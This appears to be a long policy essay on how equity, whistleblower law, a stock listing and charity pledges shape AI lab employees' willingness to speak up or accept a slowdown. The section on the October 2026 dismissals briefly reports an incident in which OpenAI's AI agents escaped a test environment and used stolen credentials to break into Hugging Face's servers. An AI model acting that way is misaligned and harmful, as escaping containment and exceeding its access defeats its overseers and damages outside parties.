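Money seems to persuade some people to speak anyway. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the American government can collect 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. These rewards are most relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry were. Healthcare did not have a higher share of frivolous lawsuits. The whistleblowers in three settled cases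 received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

This makes Call and colleagues' explanation more plausible, although Dyck and colleagues studied rewards for speaking rather than shares that people might lose. If the prospect of several million dollars can encourage employees to talk, the risk of losing that much can presumably discourage them.

Job protection seems to have achieved less. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it illegal to retaliate against employees of listed companies for reporting fraud against shareholders. Employees exposed 18 percent of frauds before the law and 13 percent afterwards. There were too few cases to conclude that the law made things worse, but there was no sign of improvement. Dyck and colleagues suggested that protecting an employee's job does little good if colleagues shun them or the employer goes bankrupt.

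About a third of the named whistleblowers seem to have spoken partly to avoid legal trouble of their own. An AI researcher has no such motive if their lab is about to do something reckless but legal. Evidence from fraud cases may therefore overstate how often people at labs would speak out about safety.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The background was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

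OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the incident. Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. Lab employees took up the term in their July open letter.

The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term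 interests.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that the company had given her access for recruiting work and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

OpenAI said all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were unrelated to speaking out about safety. It told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader agreed with the three employees' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators, and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns.

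Outsiders can't tell who is right. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could reasonably want to keep secret even from a friendly evaluator. But OpenAI could have given the researchers its reasons in writing without publishing any secrets. Balesni publicly invited it to do so and predicted that it would refuse.

The amount of equity the three held is not public. Under ordinary terms, dismissal would have ended their vesting. OpenAI's 2024 promise should protect any equity that had already vested, but the three may still depend on the company for a chance to sell it. If they own vested equity, they criticised OpenAI despite having a financial stake in it. But they had less to lose by then, because they no longer had jobs or grants to protect.

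Wang warned their colleagues that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". An employee who believes her has to consider losing their whole unvested grant, which could be worth several years' salary. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, employees who don't know those reasons may decide it is safer to stop answering METR's questions.

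Sayidali and colleagues wrote that, in a similar dispute that January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always offer another explanation.

### What does the law protect?

Whistleblower law probably doesn't protect an employee who takes a concern to an organisation like METR. In Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock explained that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect reports to private outsiders, and he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted fairly.

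California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives extra protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents at developers of the most advanced models. Most risk evaluators should qualify, but an engineer who discovers a danger by accident may not. Covered employees can report to a manager with authority to act, to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities.

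The danger has to be catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself. The law doesn't mention equity, but an employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. If the order gave them their job back, their vesting would presumably restart too, which could be worth more than damages several years later.

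The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

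Congress had passed neither version by late August. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

It is unclear whether Grassley's bill would cover lost unvested shares. It offers reinstatement, compensation and double back pay with interest, but doesn't mention equity. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think employees could probably recover vested equity and perhaps unvested equity. But courts have often treated the value of lost equity as speculative, and in Shah v. Skillz a California court held that stock options are not wages.

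Counting equity as back pay could greatly increase an award. Suppose the employee halfway through the $2 million grant earns $400,000 a year, is illegally fired, and wins in court two years later. They have lost $800,000 in salary and unvested shares now worth $4 million. Double back pay on the salary alone is $1.6 million, a third of the $4.8 million loss. If the court also counts the shares at their current value, double back pay is $9.6 million. These sums ignore interest, other damages and anything the employee has earned elsewhere, but they show why Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add equity to the definition of back pay.

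They also object that the bill would protect some reports only if the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. A lab could point to almost any response, however weak, and argue that the employee had no protection. The bill would also leave out many outside evaluators, who can see serious problems without being employees or contractors of the lab.

Another weakness is that the bill would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against a whistleblower, but not from asking employees to sign one. People may stay silent because they don't know the agreement is unenforceable, or because they can't afford to find out. In finance, the SEC dealt with this through Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to obstruct reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. The SEC can punish a company for the wording of an agreement even if the agreement never silenced anyone,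 and in one case the penalty was $18 million. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but it doesn't compensate employees for lost shares.

| Rule | What it covers | Lost unvested shares |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53 by staff who manage serious risks | Not mentioned; a court order restoring the job might restart vesting |
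| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Reports of substantial and specific dangers, and of breaches of federal law involving AI | Unclear |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, in force | Reports of securities or shareholder fraud by staff of listed companies | Possibly, because it aims to restore what the employee lost |
| SEC Rule 21F-17, in force | Agreements or actions that obstruct reports to the SEC | No |

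### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's listing in November gave its employees a legal protection that OpenAI's employees mostly lack. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that Sarbanes-Oxley may protect employees of listed AI companies who report fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules.

Suppose a listed lab tells investors that a model passed its safety tests when its evaluators know it failed. An evaluator who reports this is reporting a possible fraud against shareholders as well as a danger to the public. If the lab openly says the model failed and releases it anyway, Sarbanes-Oxley is unlikely to protect the evaluator, because releasing a dangerous model isn't in itself a securities violation. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that existing protections generally apply to reports of unlawful activity,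 whereas Grassley's bill would also cover reports of risks that are still legal.

The protection has also been unreliable. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later extended the protection to employees of such subsidiaries.

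An employee who reports a securities violation to the SEC may also earn a reward, normally 10 to 30 percent of the penalties if they exceed $1 million. On a $100 million penalty, that would be at least $10 million, enough to outweigh many employees' losses on their shares. Grassley's bill offers no such reward. If healthcare is a good guide, the chance of a reward could encourage reports more than job protection. But it might also encourage employees to present a safety problem as a problem for investors, since a safety problem alone wouldn't earn a reward.

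A stock market listing also makes insider-trading law a practical concern for ordinary staff. Employees who know about a serious undisclosed safety failure that would matter to investors generally may not sell their shares until the public learns of it. They also may not tip off a friend who will trade on it. The law allows them to sell under a plan they made before they knew, but ordinary employees must normally wait at least 30 days after adopting the plan before their first sale.

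The people who know most about a problem therefore can't legally sell their shares before they expose it. In the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, share prices fell by an average of about 20 percent in the two days around the exposure, though a few collapses raised the average. An evaluator with $5 million of shares would lose $1 million in a 20 percent fall.

An honest employee who keeps quiet about a problem still can't sell shares while they know something important that investors don't. But if the lab fixes the problem before anyone outside hears of it, the information may stop mattering to investors, and the employee can then sell at a price that disclosure hasn't lowered. Insider-trading law therefore adds to the financial appeal of a quiet fix. That may be the best outcome for everyone if the problem is an ordinary bug, but if other labs probably share the problem, it could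 leave them unaware of the danger.

Telling the public is not insider trading in itself. In Dirks v. SEC (1983), a former insurance executive had revealed a fraud to an analyst, whose clients then sold their shares. The Supreme Court found no violation, because the executive wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing personally. A lab could still sue an employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

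An employee who hopes to offset their losses by betting against the company is much more likely to break the law. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried this before realising that it violated insider-trading rules, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Dyck and colleagues cite. He then gave his information to an investor who was betting against Dynegy, but the investor didn't pay him, and a newspaper also refused to. He earned only a small consulting contract from a lawyer who was suing the company.

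## Would employees who own shares accept a slowdown?

Most employees have no formal vote on how fast their lab develops AI. But a lab can't run without them, and at OpenAI they once overturned a board decision within five days.

### The OpenAI staff letter of 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the evening of 20 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back by 22 November, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

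The staff were waiting to sell equity in a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that would value OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value that spring. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee with $2 million of vested units could hope to sell some of them soon if Altman returned, but otherwise might own part of a company whose staff had left. The sale went ahead early in 2024.

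A mass departure would also have cost the staff their unvested units and ruined the value of their vested ones. But two things reduced the financial risk of threatening to leave: Microsoft promised to match their pay, and the staff could reasonably expect the board to give in before anyone had to go.

Still, the tender offer can't explain every signature. OpenAI had only about 375 employees in January 2023, so at least half of the 770 had joined since then, and more than 300 of these newer employees must have signed. If the twelve-month cliff that OpenAI later shortened already applied, they had no vested units to sell. But their unvested units would be worth far more if the company survived, so equity may still have influenced them, though less immediately.

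They also had reasons other than money. Many admired Altman, the board had explained almost nothing, and a collapse would have wasted years of work. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that staff thought they had to choose between Altman's return and the end of the company, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. She has an interest in that account, but refusing to sign must have been uncomfortable once nine in ten colleagues had signed.

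It is also unclear whether the staff were rejecting a slowdown. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive appointed by the board, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not led to the removal. But two months earlier, Shear had argued that AI should advance at a fifth of its current speed or less, so employees who demanded Altman back were turning down a leader who wanted to go much more slowly. A board that wanted to slow down today would have to consider whether its staff might revolt in the same way.

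### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and has since reached 1,386.

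The signatories want governments and companies to be able to slow all frontier AI development later, if AI starts to improve faster than people can understand or control it. They didn't ask any lab to stop, or to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The tools they have in mind presumably include ways to check that a rival is respecting an agreed limit.

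Signing probably took little courage, because employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had already called in June for a coordinated way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Quartz (2026) reported. The signatories are a minority of those who could have signed, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by November.

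Some of them would go further than the statement. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

By September the heads of the labs were saying much the same. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace on a single Saturday. David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls were just a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

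### Why a shareholder might support only a joint slowdown

Self-interest could lead an employee to sign the statement and also oppose what Sacks proposed. Suppose two labs are equally advanced, and an employee of one owns $4 million of its shares. If both labs slow down, the employee's shares lose 10 percent of their value. If only the employee's lab slows down, customers move to the rival and the shares lose 40 percent. If only the rival slows down, the employee's shares gain 20 percent.

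Suppose also that the chance of a fatal catastrophe is 10 percent if both labs race, 9 percent if one slows down and 5 percent if both do. The employee values avoiding their own death at $10 million, so each percentage point of risk is as bad as losing $100,000. These numbers are invented, and the calculations leave out that a catastrophe would also make the shares worthless.

| Who slows down | Value of shares | Chance of catastrophe | Value after subtracting the risk |
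|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | $4 million | 10% | $3 million |
| Both labs | $3.6 million | 5% | $3.1 million |
| Only the employee's lab | $2.4 million | 9% | $1.5 million |
| Only the rival | $4.8 million | 9% | $3.9 million |

The employee is $100,000 better off if both labs slow down than if neither does, but $1.5 million worse off if only their lab slows down. So they can sincerely support a joint slowdown and oppose a unilateral one.

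Whatever the rival does, the employee gains if their own lab keeps racing. The same is true of the rival's employees, so both labs race even though everyone would prefer both to slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise between the labs wouldn't solve it, because a lab that secretly broke the promise would make its employee another $800,000 better off, so the signatories' request for tools matters more than it may seem to.

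Whether an employee would accept a slowdown also depends on how much their shares are worth. With these numbers, a joint slowdown lowers the shares' value by 10 percent and removes a risk that the employee would pay $500,000 to avoid, so anyone with less than $5 million of shares should support it. A unilateral slowdown lowers the value by 40 percent and removes a risk they would pay only $100,000 to avoid, so it appeals only to people with less than $250,000 of shares. An employee with $43.9 million of shares, the average at Anthropic, would oppose even a joint slowdown if they cared only about their money and their own life.

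Most people also care about other people's lives. An employee who would pay $2 million to reduce the risk to humanity by one percentage point would support their lab slowing down alone, because that would cost them only $1.6 million. The result also changes if the lab is far ahead, since it could then slow down for a while without losing many customers. Amodei made a similar point about countries in his September essay, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

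### Does slowing down cost shareholders money?

The example assumes that slowing down lowers the share price, but it may not. A lab that trains fewer models spends less on computing and can sell each model for longer. It may also avoid an accident or a harsh new law. If all the labs slow down, none loses customers to the others, and shareholders might even gain. But investors have paid for very fast growth, and a lab may have committed to buying computing power it would no longer need.

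The first test came on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training (pretraining) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

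*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. It was limiting its own use of one frontier model while it did more tests. After training a new frontier model, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work.

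The slowdown was limited. Anthropic kept selling all its existing models and continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he still called a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. They closed up 15.86 percent at $106.45, their highest close since the listing. At that price, the average employee's options and stock units were worth about $7.7 million more than on the previous trading day, though most employees couldn't sell.

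The delay did not necessarily cause the rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reported that the whole market went up, with the Nasdaq index gaining 1.45 percent. Even if Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the index, the market's gain explains only about 3 percentage points of the rise, but investors also had other news. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) reported rumours of unexpectedly strong revenue in November, and an analyst's forecast that annualised revenue would grow by about 10 percent that month.

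The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company, but also mentioned bargain hunting after the price fell below the offer price. The same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by 8 to 12 percent, and investors might well have valued Anthropic more highly because its AI can find such weaknesses.

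The price also swung widely on days when Anthropic announced no slowdown. It rose 10.98 percent on the previous trading day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026) and fell by more than 10 percent on its second day of trading (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). With only about a week of trading to compare, nobody can say with confidence how much the shares would have moved without Amodei's essay.

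The rise helps to rule out a very large loss to shareholders from the delay, but a modest one is still possible. If the delay alone had cut the price by 30 percent, the day's other news would have had to raise it by 66 percent to produce the same close, which is hard to believe. If the delay had cut it by 5 percent, the other news would have had to add 22 percent. That is a lot for one day, but the shares had just gained half as much in a session with no comparable announcement.

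A share price also reacts only to what investors didn't already expect. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and some investors may have feared a delay longer than six weeks. They might react very differently if Anthropic withdrew a profitable model or stopped training for a year. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI also had to pause model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI has no daily share price that could show what investors thought of the pause.

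Employees who saw their shares rise by 16 percent on the day of a delay may still fear the next delay less, even if the two events were unrelated.

### A proposal for a conditional work stoppage

So far, company leaders have decided whether to slow down. In May 2026, a member of an online forum proposed that researchers slow AI down themselves by pledging to stop work if certain conditions are met. The idea was inspired by biologists who agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The proposed pledge does not commit researchers to forfeit equity.

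The organisers would first survey researchers at frontier labs to learn under what conditions they would stop and what prevents them. If enough researchers could accept some version of the idea, a website would collect pledges. Each person would promise to stop working on more capable AI for a minimum number of months if enough researchers across the frontier labs made the same promise. The proposal does not specify the length of the stoppage or the number of signatories that would trigger it.

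The website would show how many people at each lab had signed, but would not name the signatories and would call the labs "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on. Researchers could see when the trigger was close and make plans. Once the numbers reached it, the signatories would all stop. They could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. The suggested labs included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

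This design deals with part of the prisoner's dilemma, because nobody has to stop until people at rival labs are ready to stop too. It also lowers each person's risk when many people take part. The employee in the earlier example had $4 million of equity still to vest. If ten such employees stopped work and the company fired half of them, the average loss would be $2 million each. If 1,000 stopped and the company dared to fire only one in 50, it would be $80,000 each.

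But the proposal includes no fund or insurance to cover unvested shares, though its author mentioned lost jobs and income and the possibility that some people couldn't afford to go without pay. If vesting stopped during three months of unpaid leave, $500,000 of this employee's equity would vest later than planned.

The pledge also has no means of enforcement. A researcher who quietly worked through the stoppage would keep their salary and vesting while benefiting from everyone else's sacrifice. If many people expected their colleagues to do this, the stoppage could collapse on its first day.

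There are practical obstacles as well. The website would have to confirm that signatories really worked at the labs without exposing them to their employers, and the author knew of no risk-free way to do this. The survey would probably need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a partner such as a university. Foreign researchers in America who lost their jobs might have only 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. Researchers in China could face closer attention from their government.

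Even a successful stoppage might not slow AI much. One reader estimated that less careful labs were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would have to include their researchers too. AI systems also do more of the work each month. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, Axios reported. The proposal's author agreed that researchers might be losing their chance to have a large effect.

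Nobody is publicly known to have run the survey or launched the website. The author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it on.

### Leo Gao's pledge for safety staff

Gao, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, has suggested a pledge that employees could keep without waiting for anyone else. Safety staff at the labs would promise not to work on making AI more capable. Before starting any project, even one the company called safety work, they would consider whether it would do more good than harm. They would acknowledge that capability work might bring easier promotion or more respect from colleagues, and promise to resist those temptations. They would also stay in touch with people outside the labs whose views on safety they respected.

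Gao said he had more or less followed these rules for five years at OpenAI without formally pledging to. People who follow such a pledge can keep all their shares. They may miss some promotions, and some future equity as a result, but they would lose much less than if they resigned.

One critic thought the pledge would achieve little, because safety staff help the labs build more capable AI just by working there, and said they should quit instead. Another thought it would do harm, because careful people who avoid any work that might make AI more capable will have less influence over how labs build it, and colleagues who worry less will take their place.

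The two critics also disagreed about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI to give answers that people rate highly. Its developers presented it as safety research, but it made chatbots far more useful and probably sped up the race. One critic thought this showed how easily safety work can backfire, while the other thought it showed that nobody can make AI safer without also making it more capable. Gao's pledge would have ruled out directly improving the method, though he has studied how it goes wrong.

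Another participant doubted that people would keep such promises when it became difficult. The pledge relies on each employee to judge whether a project does more good than harm, and owning shares might bias that judgement. Gao's last rule could help, since friends outside the lab are less likely to own its shares. But the pledge wouldn't slow a lab down much by itself, because it leaves everyone outside the safety teams free to carry on.

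### How OpenAI's staff challenged Greg Brockman

Employees have had more success with a smaller demand. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that spends money to elect politicians who favour the AI industry. Super PACs can raise unlimited sums for elections but may not donate directly to candidates. The group had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026.

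Some OpenAI employees saw this as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June, stated that the company had never donated to a super PAC and that employees who did so spoke only for themselves. Transformer questioned how separate OpenAI and the group were, because someone working for the group had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say".

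About ten days later, Brockman told staff that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that he had no plans to give more. In July, seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports stricter safety rules for frontier labs (Fearn, 2026). They gave about $31,000 each on average to a cause that might lower the value of any OpenAI equity they owned.

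The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's decision. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) gave the employees a leading part. Brockman's message supports this, since he mentioned the effect on staff. Nobody had to resign or forfeit equity to bring about the decision.

But the employees were asking for something that cost OpenAI very little. Brockman kept $25 million of his own money, and the company's products and revenue weren't affected. The super PAC still had plenty to spend, including $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. If the same employees asked OpenAI to hold back a profitable model, they would be asking most of their colleagues to risk some of their wealth, and far fewer might support them.

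## Does promising shares to charity remove the conflict?

Few lab employees have given up equity over safety, but many have promised it to charity. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a company programme for donating shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), and all seven founders have said they will give away most of theirs. Anthropic said in October that these commitments, together with shares the company itself has set aside, came to roughly 20 percent of its stock.

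A donation pledge may reduce the conflict of interest but usually doesn't remove it. People have less reason to protect money they don't plan to keep. Donors usually still care what their money achieves, though, and it achieves less if the share price falls.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

Each Anthropic founder has pledged to give 80 percent of their equity in the company to philanthropy. Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Sataua, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026). His stated concern was inequality, so if the pledge also made the founders better judges of risk, that would be partly luck.

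In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding, Canelakes reported. The founders have not decided when they will give, or to whom. Lawyers would probably insist on the non-binding wording even for people who fully meant to pay. Still, a founder who changed their mind could keep about $16 billion and suffer only damage to their reputation.

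The founders could give away nearly all their shares and still control the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held jointly by the founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profit. Each founder keeps a say in how that share is voted as long as they keep 2 percent of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. Such a gift may be good for safety, because the founders would still make the decisions but would have less of their own money at stake.

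Under Anthropic's employee programme, the company adds three shares for each one an early employee pledges, on up to half of the employee's equity. Newer employees get a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of their grant, according to The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, which cites Anthropic's careers page. These terms seem to apply to people who joined from 2025 onwards. The pledge by the Anthropic employee who had considered refusing equity is legally binding, but it is unclear whether every participant's is.

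According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Anthropic pays the match in non-voting stock. Each new share reduces the other shareholders' percentage of the company, so they bear the cost. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors a non-cash expense for its giving.

TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock at a share price of $95, which the company would match with about $53 billion. That implies roughly $15 billion of the pledges qualify for the 3-to-1 match and $8 billion for the 1-to-1 match. At the same price, employees' options and stock units were worth about $266 billion. Half the staff take part, but they have pledged less than a tenth of employees' equity, and their personal financial interest in the rest is unchanged.

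Anthropic announced the third arrangement, the Public Benefit Fund, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It put 5 percent of its shares (846.8 million shares) into a wholly owned subsidiary. The fund may make large gifts to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, and it might address problems such as AI's effect on workers. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. It has not said when the fund will start paying out. Until then, no charity owns any of these shares, and Anthropic decides what happens to them.

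The board may also add another 2 percent of the company to the fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price of $83, which would put the first addition at $124.50. On 4 December the shares came within 33 cents of that price. At $124.50, the fund's original shares would be worth about $105 billion and the new ones about $45 billion. A 50 percent rise in the share price could therefore more than double the fund, from $70 billion to $150 billion, so anyone who hopes the fund will do good has a reason to want that rise.

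| Arrangement | Value at the $83 offer price | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Revocable and not legally binding |
| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion | Legally binding in at least one case |
| Company match | About $46 billion | Depends on what employees donate |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to a subsidiary it owns |

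Together these come to about $248 billion, and every $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $3 billion.

### What OpenAI allows

OpenAI's employees need the company's permission to donate shares, as they do to sell them. The Verge reported that OpenAI had told current and former staff with eligible shares that they could donate some. The offer came about 18 months later than the company had promised, and staff had only a short time to accept it. Someone who received a six-figure grant in 2019 might be able to donate millions.

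OpenAI had used the prospect of donating shares to attract recruits, so the delay annoyed people who had joined partly for that reason. The company isn't known to match its employees' gifts.

### What happens when an employee pledges half

Suppose an early Anthropic employee owns $4 million of shares and pledges half of them. Charity gets $2 million from the employee and $6 million from the company's match, and the employee keeps $2 million. The employee's private stake in the share price has halved. But they also care about the charity's $8 million, which depends on the price too, so the total they care about has grown from $4 million to $10 million.

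If holding back a model cut the share price by 30 percent, the employee would lose $600,000, compared with $1.2 million if they had never pledged. The charities would lose $2.4 million.

Whether the employee now has more reason to protect the share price depends on *w*, the value they place on a dollar for charity relative to a dollar for themselves. Before the pledge, the shares were worth $4 million to them. Afterwards, the shares are worth 2 + 8*w* million dollars to them, which is more than $4 million if *w* is above one quarter. The pledge was a good deal for the employee only under the same condition, since they gave up $2 million for themselves so that charity would get $8 million. So anyone who pledges because they think the trade is worthwhile ends up, by their own values, with a bigger stake in the share price.

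The same is true of the 1-to-1 match, though the effect is smaller. A newer employee with $4 million in shares can pledge $1 million and have it matched, which raises the combined value of the employee's and the charity's shares from $4 million to $5 million. However, people who pledge mainly for the tax deduction or to please their colleagues may care little about the charity's share, in which case their stake in the price does fall.

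Some donors seem to have increased their financial exposure to the company even further for the sake of charity. An Anthropic employee who had helped colleagues plan their giving believed that many of them had used the money from earlier share sales to exercise more options, rather than to reduce their dependence on the company. For tax reasons, this could greatly increase how much they could donate if the share price rose.

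The match also makes it harder to resign in protest. If the employee has another $4 million still to vest and intends to pledge half of that too, leaving would cost them $2 million of their own money and presumably cost their chosen charities $8 million, since the employee can't donate shares they never receive. An altruist who might have given up their own money could feel obliged to stay for the charities' sake.

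Once the charity sells the shares, the $8 million is in cash and the employee's only remaining stake is the $2 million they kept. A donation followed by a quick sale therefore reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. The lock-up prevents most Anthropic employees from doing this before the spring.

| What the employee does with $4 million of shares | What charity gets | Employee's loss if the price falls 30% | Charity's loss |
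|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | Nothing | $1.2 million | None |
| Pledges half with a 3-to-1 match | $8 million in shares | $600,000 | $2.4 million |
| Donates half, and the charity sells before the fall | $8 million in cash | $600,000 | None |
| Forfeits everything | Nothing | None | None |

For the founders, even the conflict from the wealth they keep would remain very large. A founder who gives away 80 percent of $20 billion still has $4 billion. If nearly all of that is in Anthropic, a 30 percent fall in the share price reduces their wealth by almost 30 percent, so they might mind the fall about as much as they would have before giving.

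### Would a donor take fewer risks?

A pledge does leave employees with less to spend on themselves, so they have less reason to approve a dangerous model. It also changes the decision for anyone who weighs the consequences honestly. In the earlier example, a purely selfish shareholder would release a model that would kill 8 million people on average. If a good charity can save a life for $5,000, the $2.4 million that the employee's charities would lose could have saved 480 people, so an employee who cared equally about everyone would hold the model back.

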